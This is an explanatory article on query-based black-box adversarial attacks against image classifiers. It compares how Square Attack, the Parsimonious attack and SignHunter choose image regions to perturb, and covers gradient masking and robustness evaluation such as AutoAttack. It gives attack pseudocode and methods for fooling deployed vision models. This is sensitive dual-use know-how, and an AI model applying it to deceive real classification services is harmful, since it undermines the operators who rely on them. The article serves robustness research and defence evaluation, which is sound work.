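# Update regions in black-box adversarial attacks: which part of an image to change at each query

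## What does an attack that changes one image area per query do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration to an image can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by adding values no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They could compute the alteration directly because they had the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access.

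Many attackers have no access to a model's weights. A commercial image-recognition service, for example, returns a result for each picture but keeps the weights private. An attack that relies only on sending images and reading the results is called a black-box attack, and each request is a query. Because a service can count, charge for or cut off requests, researchers rank black-box attacks largely by how few queries they need.

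Some black-box attacks change the perturbation (the pattern they add to the image) in one area at a time. This area is called the update region. After each change, the attack sends the new image to the model and keeps the change if it helped. The size, shape and position of the regions, and the order in which the attack changes them, affect how many queries it needs before the model makes a mistake.

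### Scores, the limit and the loss

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how much the model's reply contains. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees a number for every class, for example 0.48 for "cat" and 0.43 for "fox". In a label-only (or "decision-based") attack, the attacker sees only the top label, "cat". Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) say in *Random Logit Scaling* that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

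Let x be the original image and δ the perturbation. The usual constraint, the L∞ limit, keeps every value in δ between −ε and +ε, for each pixel and colour channel. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, common choices for ε are 4/255 and 0.05, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The sum x + δ must also be a valid image, so the attack clips values below 0 or above 1.

The attack then needs a single number that records progress. If f_k is the score of class k and y is the true class, the loss is

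L = (highest f_k among the wrong classes) − f_y.

In the cat example, L is 0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05. The loss is negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong. Its value also shows how close the attack is to succeeding, which the label alone would not. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss in this form. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) minimizes the same quantity with the opposite sign, which is equivalent.

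### The loop

Oe and colleagues describe the common core of these attacks in three steps: extract an area, change the perturbation in it collectively, then compute the loss and keep the change if the loss went up. As pseudocode, with T for the query budget:

```
δ    ← starting pattern of +ε and −ε
best ← L(clip(x + δ))                  # first query
while best ≤ 0 and queries used < T:
    A   ← choose an update region
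    δ'  ← δ with the values inside A changed
    new ← L(clip(x + δ'))              # one query
    if new > best:                     # acceptance test
        δ ← δ',  best ← new
return clip(x + δ)
```

Attacks in this family differ almost entirely in the line that chooses A. They don't model the target or estimate its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and they store only the best perturbation so far.

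Because of the acceptance test, the best loss can never go down, but the loop can get stuck. Suppose changing two regions together would raise the loss, but changing either one alone would lower it. The loop tries each change separately and rejects it, so it never makes both changes.

The test also relies on scores being comparable between queries. Dashtbani and colleagues exploit this weakness with a defence that rescales the model's raw outputs by a random factor at each query. The predicted label stays the same, but comparing the new score with the best so far is no longer a reliable way to tell whether a change helped.

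### Why the perturbation uses only +ε and −ε

The limit allows any value between −ε and +ε, yet the pseudocode uses only the two extremes. The reason comes from a linear approximation. For small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ g_i δ_i,

where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel value i. Each term in the sum depends on one δ_i only, so the attacker can maximise them separately. Where g_i is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The total gain is ε times the sum of all the |g_i|. Geometrically, the permitted perturbations form a box and the best one sits at a corner. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for a linear model such as logistic regression.

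But deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions. So the derivation only motivates the use of corners, and the evidence for them has to come from what strong attacks do in practice.

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, looked at this. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps and may stop anywhere in the box, until it converged. The target was an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images so that it resists them, for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Most of the resulting values lay at −ε or +ε, and the authors report similar results on ImageNet. An attack confined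 to the corners therefore probably gives up little. (Pixels near pure black or white are an exception, since clipping stops them short of the full ε.)

The attacker now has a discrete problem, which is to pick a sign for each value. An ImageNet picture at 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels has 268,203 values, so there are 2^268,203 possible combinations of signs. However, the attack can often succeed without the correct sign for most values. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, gave the one-step attack correct signs for only some of the values, on three networks with 1,000 images each. Correct signs for the 30% of values with the largest gradients were enough to make the networks misclassify about 70% of the images.

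### Setting a region and flipping it

With two allowed values, there are two natural ways to change a region, and descriptions of these attacks do not always make clear which one is used.

*Setting* gives every value in the region the same sign. Square Attack, which places squares at random, does this separately for each colour channel by adding either +2ε or −2ε to every value in the square and clipping the result back into the box. With +2ε, a value at −ε moves to +ε and a value already at +ε stays there.

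*Flipping* reverses every sign in the region, so each +ε becomes −ε and each −ε becomes +ε. Superpixel Attack does this. Every value in the region changes by the full 2ε, and any pattern in the region remains, with its signs reversed.

In the linear approximation, flipping region A changes the loss by −2 Σ g_i δ_i, summed over A. Setting A to sign s changes it by 2sε Σ g_i, summed only over the values in A that had the other sign. If the whole region already has a single sign, as blocks on a fixed grid often do, setting it to the opposite sign is the same as flipping it. The two operations differ when regions overlap and earlier changes have left a mixture of signs in A. Setting replaces that mixture with a single sign, which is useful if neighbouring values should agree and harmful if the mixture was helping the attack.

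Setting the signs in a square can also waste a query. If each of the three colour channels in the square already has a uniform sign, and the attack draws new signs at random, one time in eight the new signs match the old ones and the image doesn't change.

### A toy example

Suppose an image has a loss of −0.05 under the starting perturbation, and the update regions are its four quarters. Flipping them changes the loss by −0.06, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.08, respectively. Each change is the same regardless of whether the other quarters have been flipped, as is true if the loss is linear.

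| Query | Quarter flipped | Change | Loss returned | Kept? | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | −0.05 | – | −0.05 |
| 2 | top left | −0.06 | −0.11 | no | −0.05 |
| 3 | top right | +0.02 | −0.03 | yes | −0.03 |
| 4 | bottom left | −0.04 | −0.07 | no | −0.03 |
| 5 | bottom right | +0.08 | +0.05 | yes | +0.05 |

The attack keeps two flips, the loss ends above zero, and the model misclassifies the image on the fifth query.

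Small as it is, the example already contains the main difficulty. Had the attack started with the bottom right quarter, the loss would have gone straight to +0.03 and the attack would have finished on query 2. Had it flipped the whole image as one region, the four changes would have added up to exactly zero, and the acceptance test would have thrown away a move that contained a gain of 0.10. The model, the limit and the acceptance test are identical in all three cases, and only the choice of region differs. (SignHunter, the attack that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proposed, in fact begins with the whole image and goes on to halves and then quarters, undoing any flip that lowers the loss.)

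### How researchers score these attacks

The success rate is the share of images that the model misclassifies after the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly. The two add up to 100% only if the success rate counts every test image, including those the model misclassified before the attack. Oe and colleagues count that way, but Moon and colleagues attack only images that the model first classified correctly.

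The two conventions can give success rates that differ by a factor of two, so comparing rates across papers can be misleading if the denominators differ. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an adversarially trained ImageNet model that classified 63.4% of clean images correctly. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 46.8%. The success rate is 53.2% when counted over all images, but about 26% when counted over only the images that the model originally classified correctly.

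Papers report query counts as a mean and a median, usually over successful attacks only. The mean can be much higher than the median because a few images take hundreds or thousands of queries. On VGG-16-BN, an older ImageNet classifier, Square Attack needed a mean of 31 queries but a median of 1, so the starting pattern was enough in at least half of its successful attacks.

Leaving out the failures can also make a weaker attack look more efficient, as Moon and colleagues point out. An attack that breaks the hard images includes their high query counts in its average, while a weaker attack fails on those images and so leaves them out. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this under a different limit, one on the overall (L2) size of the perturbation. On the Inception v3 classifier, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 651, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and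 Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that all the compared attacks could break, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647. Mean queries are hard to interpret without the success rate and, preferably, a comparison on shared images.

### Why evaluators run them

Researchers who test a defence usually have the model's weights, but they still run black-box attacks because gradients can be misleading. A defence may leave the model as fragile as before and only make its gradients useless, for instance by adding randomness or a step that has no derivative. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the model looks robust. This effect is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year and found that seven relied on it. Its attacks broke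 six of the seven completely and the other one partially.

One warning sign listed in their paper is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

Croce and Hein built this check into AutoAttack, a standard test suite that runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image. One CIFAR-10 defence in their 2020 tests shows why Square Attack is included. The defence's published robust accuracy was 52.4%. Under the three gradient-based attacks, its accuracy was 32%, 40% and 79%. The last figure equals the model's accuracy on clean images, so that attack had no effect.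 Under Square Attack, accuracy fell to 20%.

That result was unusual. On the other 27 deterministic CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested under an L∞ limit, at least one gradient-based attack did better than Square Attack, often by around ten percentage points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square Attack was the weakest of the suite's four attacks against its defence, and treats this as the expected pattern for a model that doesn't mask its gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes the opposite pattern in a defence that compresses images before classifying them. That defence held up against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks.

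A good result on this check is weak evidence, though. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the warning signs from 2018 miss some cases of masking, so a defence can show none of them and still be unsound. Some attacks that use only scores also fail to get past masking. On a defended model for handwritten digits, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that robust accuracy was 62.4% after one run of PGD and 4.1% after 10,000 restarts. It was 6.1% after a single run of Square Attack, but 62.1% after SignHunter, which also uses only scores and changes one region at a time.

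Randomised defences are even harder to attack, because noise in the scores makes the test for accepting a change unreliable. Croce and Hein tried to reduce this noise by averaging the loss over 20 passes through the model before each decision, and cut the number of steps to 1,000 to offset the extra passes. Square Attack lowered one such defence's accuracy from 82.4% on clean images to 78.6%, while the best gradient-based attack lowered it to 48.8%.

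## Why change a whole area instead of single pixels?

The smallest update region is one value, meaning one pixel in one colour channel. An attack could try each value in turn and keep the changes that raise the loss. If the loss were linear, this would eventually change every value in the right direction, but the attack would run out of queries long before then. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, calculate that measuring the gradient one value at a time takes 268,204 queries on the Inception v3 classifier, one for the unchanged image and one for each value. Their experiments allow at most 10,000 queries per image.

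Changing only a few important pixels doesn't solve the problem either. Under the L∞ limit, a value with gradient g_i can add at most 2ε|g_i| to the loss. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradient was not strongly concentrated in a few pixels, or in a few components when they represented it with wavelets or principal components. An attack therefore has to change many values, and with a limited number of queries it has to change them in groups.

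### The gain from moving a region

If the attack moves every value in region A from −ε to +ε, the linear approximation gives

change in L ≈ 2ε Σ g_i, summed over A.

The gradients keep their signs in this sum, so opposite signs cancel. If four values have gradients 3, 2, 4 and 1, the sum is 10, and moving the values together raises the loss by 20ε. If the gradients are 3, −2, 4 and −5, the sum is zero, and moving the values together leaves the loss unchanged, although choosing the right sign for each value separately would have raised it a lot.

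Changing a whole region can raise the loss more per query than changing a single value. Suppose that in a 10 × 10 region, 60 of the gradients are +1 and 40 are −1. Changing all 100 values from −ε to +ε raises the loss by 2ε × 20 = 40ε in one query, while changing a single value raises it by at most 2ε. However, the region change leaves 40 values with the wrong sign. Given enough queries, changing single values would always do at least as well, because an attack could use 100 queries to test each value in the region and correct every wrong sign.

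### One shared sign or many independent ones

An attack could also change a whole region but draw +ε or −ε separately for each value, instead of using one sign throughout. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the two options in an appendix to the Square Attack paper. They assume that the gradient consists of h × h blocks and that all values within a block have the same sign. The attack picks one block at random and adds either +2ε or −2ε to each value. They compute the average absolute change in the loss.

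With a shared sign, nothing cancels. The change is 2ε times the sum of the |g_i| in the block.

With independent signs, the contributions add up like the steps of a random walk and mostly cancel. By the Khintchine inequality, the average size of the change is between √2·ε and 2ε times the square root of the sum of the g_i². If every gradient is +1, the sum of the |g_i| is h² and this square root is h. A shared sign therefore gives a change of 2εh², while independent signs give an average size on the order of 2εh.

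For a 10 × 10 block, that is 200ε with a shared sign and between 14ε and 20ε with independent signs. The average for independent signs is about 16ε, because a random walk of 100 unit steps ends on average about 8 units from where it started. The ratio of the shared-sign value to this average is about 12.5, and it grows in proportion to the side of the block, reaching about 35 for a 28 × 28 block.

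The calculation leaves out clipping. If the block starts with an even mixture of signs, half of the values are already where a shared sign would put them. Both figures then halve, to 100ε and 8ε, and the ratio stays the same. But if every value in the block starts with the wrong sign, the advantage disappears. Independent signs then correct about half of the values, for a gain of about 100ε each time. A shared sign gains 200ε half of the time and nothing the other half, which is the same on average. So the argument works best where the perturbation is still a mixture, as it is when Square Attack begins with random stripes one pixel wide. (The query counts that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured also favour the shared sign.)

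The argument depends much more heavily on the assumption that gradients within a block agree. This table gives the average size of the change, without clipping, for a 10 × 10 region in which every gradient is +1 or −1:

| Gradients in the region | Shared sign | Independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| all the same | 200ε | 16ε |
| 60 of one sign, 40 of the other | 40ε | 16ε |
| 54 of one sign, 46 of the other | 16ε | 16ε |
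| signs unrelated to each other | 16ε | 16ε |
| alternating like a chessboard | 0 | 16ε |

Changing all the pixels in an area in the same direction works better than changing single pixels even if only a small majority of their gradients share a sign. If neighbouring gradients are unrelated, it is no worse on average. It does badly only when the positive and negative gradients almost exactly cancel.

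### Are neighbouring gradients alike?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and Ilyas and colleagues proposed that their gradients are similar too. To test this, they computed the true gradient for 5,000 ImageNet images, divided it into square tiles and replaced every value in a tile with the tile's average. They measured the cosine similarity between the tiled gradient and the original, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity fell as the tiles grew but stayed fairly high for large tiles. If gradients had no spatial pattern, tiles k pixels wide would give a similarity of only about 1/k.

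The Bandits attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and improves it with each pair of queries. It was tested in two versions, one with a separate entry in the estimate for every colour value of every pixel, and one with a single entry per colour channel for each tile of 6 × 6 pixels. On Inception v3, with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 images, tiling cut the failure rate from 11.6% to 4.6% and the mean number of queries from 1,781 to 1,117. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Andriushchenko and colleagues later found an error in how the released code selected its test images. After correcting it, they measured 3.4% failures and 957 queries for the tiled version.

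Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, ran an even simpler test, with no search. They divided each image into equal tiles and added +ε or −ε to each tile at random. This single attempt often fooled the model at ε = 0.05. They repeated the test on Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16-bn with four values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1. The same number of tiles worked best for all three networks and all four values, although the noise fooled Inception v3 less often than the other two.

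The linear approximation connects this result to the cosine measurement. Random tile noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, but the typical size of the change is ε × k × c × |g|, where k is the tile width, c is the cosine similarity at that width and |g| is the length of the gradient vector. If neighbouring gradients were unrelated, c would be about 1/k and larger tiles would be no better than single pixels. Because c falls more slowly than that at first, larger tiles change the loss more, and the model is more likely to make a mistake. Beyond some width, tiles cover gradients that partly cancel out, and the benefit shrinks. The best tile size should therefore be somewhere in the middle, though real networks aren't linear and the noise may also work in other ways.

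*Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measured the correlation between true gradient values within a 9 × 9 window. It reports substantial correlation both for 100 images of handwritten digits on LeNet, a small network, and for 50 ImageNet images on VGG16-bn.

But neighbouring pixels have less similar gradients at edges. In *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (2023), Liu, Huang and colleagues sorted pairs of adjacent pixels from 50 ImageNet images into five groups by how much their values differed, then counted how often the two gradients had the same sign in each group. The larger the difference in pixel value, the less often the signs agreed. Sign agreement is a more direct test than cosine similarity, because terms in a region's sum don't cancel when their signs agree. The result suggests that changing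 a square across an object's outline will often gain less than changing one of the same size inside the object.

The evidence for adversarially trained models is less direct. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) examined an adversarially trained ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and found that clean and attacked images differed mainly in low frequencies, meaning patterns that change slowly across the image. The filters in the model's first layer were also smoother than those of a normally trained network. Both findings suggest that neighbouring gradients agree at least as well in adversarially trained models as in normally trained ones, but neither is a direct measurement of that agreement. However, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training often concentrates saliency, a measure of how much each pixel matters to the output, on fewer pixels.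 If gradients follow the same pattern, changing many regions will achieve little, and finding the right ones will matter more.

Block-based attacks can succeed against adversarially trained models. Moon and colleagues tested attacks on one such CIFAR-10 model, using 1,000 images and up to 20,000 queries per image. Their block-based attack succeeded on 48.0% of the images, compared with 38.6% for Bandits and 29.5% for NES, an older attack that estimates gradients without grouping pixels. A 20-step white-box PGD attack succeeded on 47.2%. These attacks differ in many ways besides grouping, so the differences in success rate can't be attributed to blocks alone.

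All the networks named in these measurements are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and compare the patches with each other. The measurements therefore don't show whether gradients at neighbouring pixels are as similar in vision transformers.

### How much blocks reduce the search

A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Dividing each colour channel into blocks of 28 × 28 pixels gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 regions, fewer by a factor of 28² = 784. The table shows how the number of blocks falls as block size increases, and the gain from changing one block from −ε to +ε when all its gradients are +1.

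| Block side | Number of blocks | Gain per block | Full passes in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 2ε | 0.07 |
| 4 | 9,408 | 32ε | 1.1 |
| 7 | 3,072 | 98ε | 3.3 |
| 14 | 768 | 392ε | 13 |
| 28 | 192 | 1,568ε | 52 |
| 56 | 48 | 6,272ε | 208 |

An attack that changes one value at a time would use up its 10,000 queries after testing less than 7% of the image. With blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, there are only 192 blocks across the three color channels, so the attack could test the whole image 52 times. Moon and colleagues also start with 192 blocks on ImageNet, dividing a 256 × 256 perturbation into blocks of 32 × 32.

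Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *SoK* from a survey of 164 black-box attacks. They say the key for score-based attacks that don't estimate gradients is to search a low-dimensional space and translate the result back into a full image.

Blocks make the search smaller, but they also help because the gradients within a block tend to have the same sign. Dividing the 150,528 values into 192 random groups, each with 784 values scattered across the image, would make the search just as small, but most of each group's gradients would cancel. If every gradient had size 1 and a random sign, a group's sum would typically be about 28 in magnitude, compared with 784 for a block whose gradients all agree.

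### What coarse regions miss

A coarse region can't reproduce a pattern finer than itself. The extreme case is a gradient that alternates like a chessboard, with g = (−1)^(k+l) at row k and column l. A square with an even side contains equal numbers of +1s and −1s, so changing its perturbation from −ε to +ε doesn't change the loss. In a square with an odd side, one value is left uncancelled, so the same change can raise the loss by 2ε, no more than changing a single pixel can. A perturbation that matched the chessboard would raise the loss by ε for every value in the image.

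Andriushchenko and colleagues use this kind of example to explain a gap in their theory. They prove that random search eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, provided that the loss is smooth and there is no limit on the perturbation. The proof requires the updates to make some progress, on average, against any possible gradient. Independent signs meet this condition, but the chessboard shows that shared signs don't. The guarantee therefore covers only independent signs, which gain less than shared signs when neighbouring gradients agree. (The appendix prints the chessboard's exponent as kl instead of k + l. With kl, every 2 × 2 square adds up to 2 and the example doesn't work.)

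Real networks do produce fine patterns of this sort. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example with a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the filter's four weights, three of which are +1 and one −1, so the gradient repeats those weights across the image. The values cancel only partially, since each 2 × 2 square of the gradient adds up to 2 instead of the 4 it would reach if all the signs agreed. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found chessboard patterns in the gradients of ResNet-50 and traced them to max pooling, a step that shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The patterns appeared even in an untrained network, so they come from the architecture.

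An attack can often succeed without this detail because it doesn't need every gradient sign to be right. The correct signs don't have to be those of the largest gradients, either. Ilyas and colleagues used the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% were correct in total. A single step with ε = 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images.

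The missing detail can matter on harder images. Once every block has its best sign, flipping any one sign lowers the loss, so only smaller regions can raise it further. Many attacks shrink their regions for this reason. Meunier and colleagues compared a coarser and a finer tiling on Inception v3, with 10,000 images, ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. They used evolution strategies, which make random changes to all the tiles at once and move towards the changes that work.

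| Search method | 30 tiles: mean queries | 30 tiles: success | 50 tiles: mean queries | 50 tiles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 466 | 95.2% | 510 | 97.3% |
| Diagonal CMA | 533 | 97.2% | 623 | 98.7% |
| CMA | 589 | 98.9% | 630 | 99.2% |
| Diagonal CMA, only ±ε | 424 | 97.7% | 485 | 97.4% |

The coarser tiling needed fewer queries with all four methods, but with three of them the attack also succeeded on fewer images, so part of the reduction may come from leaving the harder images out of the query count. That can't explain the reduction in the last row, where the coarser tiling also had a slightly higher success rate.

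## How do attacks on a fixed grid choose the next block?

With only 192 blocks on an image, an attack has spare queries. It can go through the blocks in any order, or use some queries to find out which blocks are worth changing first. The Parsimonious attack, SignHunter and CorrAttack choose the next block in quite different ways.

### Parsimonious attack: re-test the most promising block

Moon and colleagues treat the choice of signs as the choice of a set. S is the set of blocks at +ε, and all other blocks are at −ε. F(S) is the loss for that pattern. (They use cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, instead of L.) The marginal gain of a block e is

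Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S),

the change in loss when e moves from −ε to +ε and nothing else changes. If the attack already knows F(S), each gain costs one query.

A plain greedy search would measure the gain of every block outside S, add the best one, and then measure all the others again. Adding 96 of 192 blocks this way takes 13,872 queries, which is more than the usual budget of 10,000. Parsimonious attack avoids most of the re-testing by keeping a priority queue, a list of blocks sorted by their last measured gain:

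1. Start with S empty, so that every block is at −ε. Measure the gain of each block and put it in the queue.
2. Take the top block and measure its gain again, because S may have changed since the last measurement.
3. If the new gain is positive and still beats the stored gain of the next block, add the block to S. If it beats the next block but isn't positive, stop adding. Otherwise, put the block back with its new gain. Repeat from step 2.
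4. Do the same in reverse, moving blocks in S back to −ε as long as this raises the loss.
5. Split every block into four smaller ones that keep its sign, and start again on the finer grid.

Suppose an image has four blocks and the loss is −0.25 when all of them are at −ε. Block A lies between B and C and has much the same effect as they do.

| Query | Test | Change in loss | What the attack does | Loss afterwards |
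|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all at −ε | – | – | −0.25 |
| 2 | A to +ε | +0.16 | puts A in the queue | −0.25 |
| 3 | B to +ε | +0.14 | puts B in the queue | −0.25 |
| 4 | C to +ε | +0.12 | puts C in the queue | −0.25 |
| 5 | D to +ε | −0.04 | puts D in the queue, then adds A | −0.09 |
| 6 | B again | +0.04 | puts B back, below C | −0.09 |
| 7 | C again | +0.06 | adds C | −0.03 |
| 8 | B again | +0.02 | adds B | −0.01 |
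| 9 | D again | −0.04 | stops adding | −0.01 |
| 10 | A back to −ε | +0.02 | removes A | +0.01 |

A was the best single block, but the attack succeeds only after removing it.

The simple loop from the first section would have been faster here. If it had tested A, B, C and D in order, kept every improvement and then returned to A, it would have finished on query 6. Measuring all the gains before changing anything delays the first change, and on a perfectly linear loss it would bring no benefit. The simple loop would have set every block correctly after n + 1 queries, when Parsimonious attack would only be adding its first block. Ranking the blocks can therefore help only when the gains depend on each other and a good early choice leads to a better final set.

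Moon and colleagues shorten the delay by working through the blocks in batches of 64. The attack measures the gain from each block in a batch, adds and removes blocks within the batch, and moves on to the next. It also does only one round of adding and one of removing per batch before it moves to a finer grid.

### What happens when gains don't shrink

Re-testing only the top block is safe if gains can only shrink as S grows. A block with a stored gain of 0.02 can then never be worth more than 0.02, so the attack can ignore it while better blocks are available. A function with this property of diminishing gains is submodular. Formally, whenever S₁ is contained in S₂ and e is in neither,

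Δ(e | S₁) ≥ Δ(e | S₂).

A classifier's loss doesn't have to behave like this. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with an "image" of only two values, x₁ and x₂, both starting at 0, with ε = 1. The model is a logistic regression with both weights equal to −1, so its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)).

| Values at +1 (the rest at −1) | x₁ + x₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.127 |
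| one | 0 | 0.693 |
| both | 2 | 2.127 |

Moving the second value to +1 gains 0.57 by itself but 1.43 after the first value has moved. The queue would store 0.57 as an upper bound, although the true gain had more than doubled.

In this small case the attack still finds the best pattern, because both gains are positive. On a real image, a block like this could stay low in the queue while the attack adds weaker blocks. If its stored gain was negative, the attack might stop adding blocks without testing it again.

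The choice of loss causes this particular failure. Cross-entropy is nearly flat where the model is confident and steeper where it is not, so the first change makes the second more valuable. If L is computed from the model's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, the same example is linear and each value gains exactly 2. Using L still doesn't make a deep network submodular, because the network isn't linear.

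For a submodular function that is never negative, there is a guarantee. A search that keeps adding and removing blocks until neither helps ends with a set S such that either S or its complement (the same pattern with all signs flipped) reaches at least a third of the best possible value. Two weaker results survive without submodularity. First, the search still ends at a local optimum, where no single addition or removal raises the loss. Second, one of the two patterns reaches at least a third of

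F(best set) + ξλ,

provided this sum isn't negative. Here λ measures the worst violation of diminishing gains by any pair of blocks. It is 0 for a submodular function and −0.87 in the counterexample. The factor ξ depends on how the search's set and the best set overlap, and it grows with roughly the square of the number of blocks.

This second result is too weak to be useful at realistic sizes. Suppose there are 192 blocks, each set contains half of them, and the two sets share 48. Then ξ is 9,168, and even a λ of −0.001 lowers the bound by about 9. A cross-entropy loss of 9 means the model gives the true class a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so the bound would usually fall to zero or below. The attack also takes shortcuts that neither result covers, such as stopping after one round and re-testing only the top of the queue.

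The better argument for the method is that it works in practice. Moon and colleagues compared it with white-box PGD in attacks on an adversarially trained network, using 100 CIFAR-10 images. Greedily adding blocks reached about the same loss as PGD, and both adding and removing blocks reached a slightly higher loss.

### How many queries Parsimonious attack needs

On CIFAR-10, the attack starts with blocks 4 pixels wide, giving 192 blocks, the same number as on ImageNet. Moon and colleagues compared it with Bandits and NES on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and on Inception v3. The last row is for a targeted attack, which must make the model choose one particular wrong class.

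| Test | Query budget | Parsimonious: success, mean queries | Bandits: success, mean queries | NES: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20,000 | 48.0%, 1,261 | 38.6%, 1,877 | 29.5%, 2,872 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 10,000 | 98.5%, 722 | 94.9%, 1,030 | 80.3%, 1,660 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | 10,000 | 81.3%, 2,141 | 72.4%, 2,318 | 48.2%, 3,598 |
| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | 100,000 | 99.9%, 7,485 | 92.3%, 26,421 | 99.7%, 16,284 |

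The gap is wider on images that NES also attacked successfully. For those images, on ImageNet with ε = 0.05, Parsimonious attack averaged 376 queries and Bandits averaged 603.

The Parsimonious attack used a median of 237 queries in that test. One pass over 192 blocks takes 192 queries to measure the first gains, at least one re-test for nearly every block added, and one removal test for every block in S. If half the blocks end up at +ε, the pass takes about 384 queries. So at least half of the successful attacks finished before the end of the first pass, without using any smaller blocks.

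### SignHunter: flip everything, then halves, then quarters

SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, goes through blocks in a fixed order without first measuring the gain from each. It treats the image as one list of n values and flips the whole list, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, down to single values. It keeps a flip unless the loss falls.

If the loss is linear, flipping a section helps when the values with the wrong sign have a larger total gradient magnitude than those with the right sign. Suppose all gradients are equally large and the starting pattern is right in the first half of the list and wrong in the second. Flipping everything leaves the loss unchanged, so the attack keeps the flip. It then flips the first half, which makes every sign right. This takes three queries, including one for the starting pattern, while flipping one value at a time would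 take n + 1 queries for n values.

That works only because the wrong signs fill exactly one half of the list. If right and wrong signs alternated, every section with an even number of values would be a tie, and the attack would yield no information until it reached single values.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly refer to the quarters as quadrants, but their pseudocode flips consecutive entries in the list. On an image stored row by row, the quarters are horizontal strips. For a 4 × 4 image with one colour channel, the sections look like this, with a number for each section:

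```
whole     halves    quarters  eighths
1111      1111      1111      1122
1111      1111      2222      3344
1111      2222      3333      5566
1111      2222      4444      7788
```

Oe and colleagues also describe SignHunter's regions as equal horizontal sections. In a 224 × 224 colour image that stores each pixel's three colour values together, dividing the image into 32 sections gives strips of seven full rows. With 256 sections, each is a line 196 pixels long and one pixel high. A 14 × 14 square has the same number of pixels, much closer together. Gradients agree less over larger areas, so they should cancel more in the line than in the square.

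Some software libraries store the red, green and blue channels one after the other instead. The first half of the list is then the entire red channel plus the top half of the green one. The regions SignHunter tries therefore depend on a storage format that is unrelated to the picture or the model.

Testing all the levels takes at most 2^(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) queries, which is 2n if n is a power of two and less than 4n otherwise. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that, if the linear approximation holds, after these queries SignHunter is at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true gradient. The last level alone guarantees this because it tests every value separately, and starting there would take only n + 1 queries. The larger sections are therefore useful only for making progress early.

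On ImageNet, only the attack's early progress matters, because finishing every level for a 299 × 299 image would take about 2n = 536,406 queries. With 10,000 queries, the attack finishes the level with sections of 66 values and less than a quarter of the next, which has sections of 33. If it completes the last level on a smaller image, it applies the signs it has found and starts again from the changed image.

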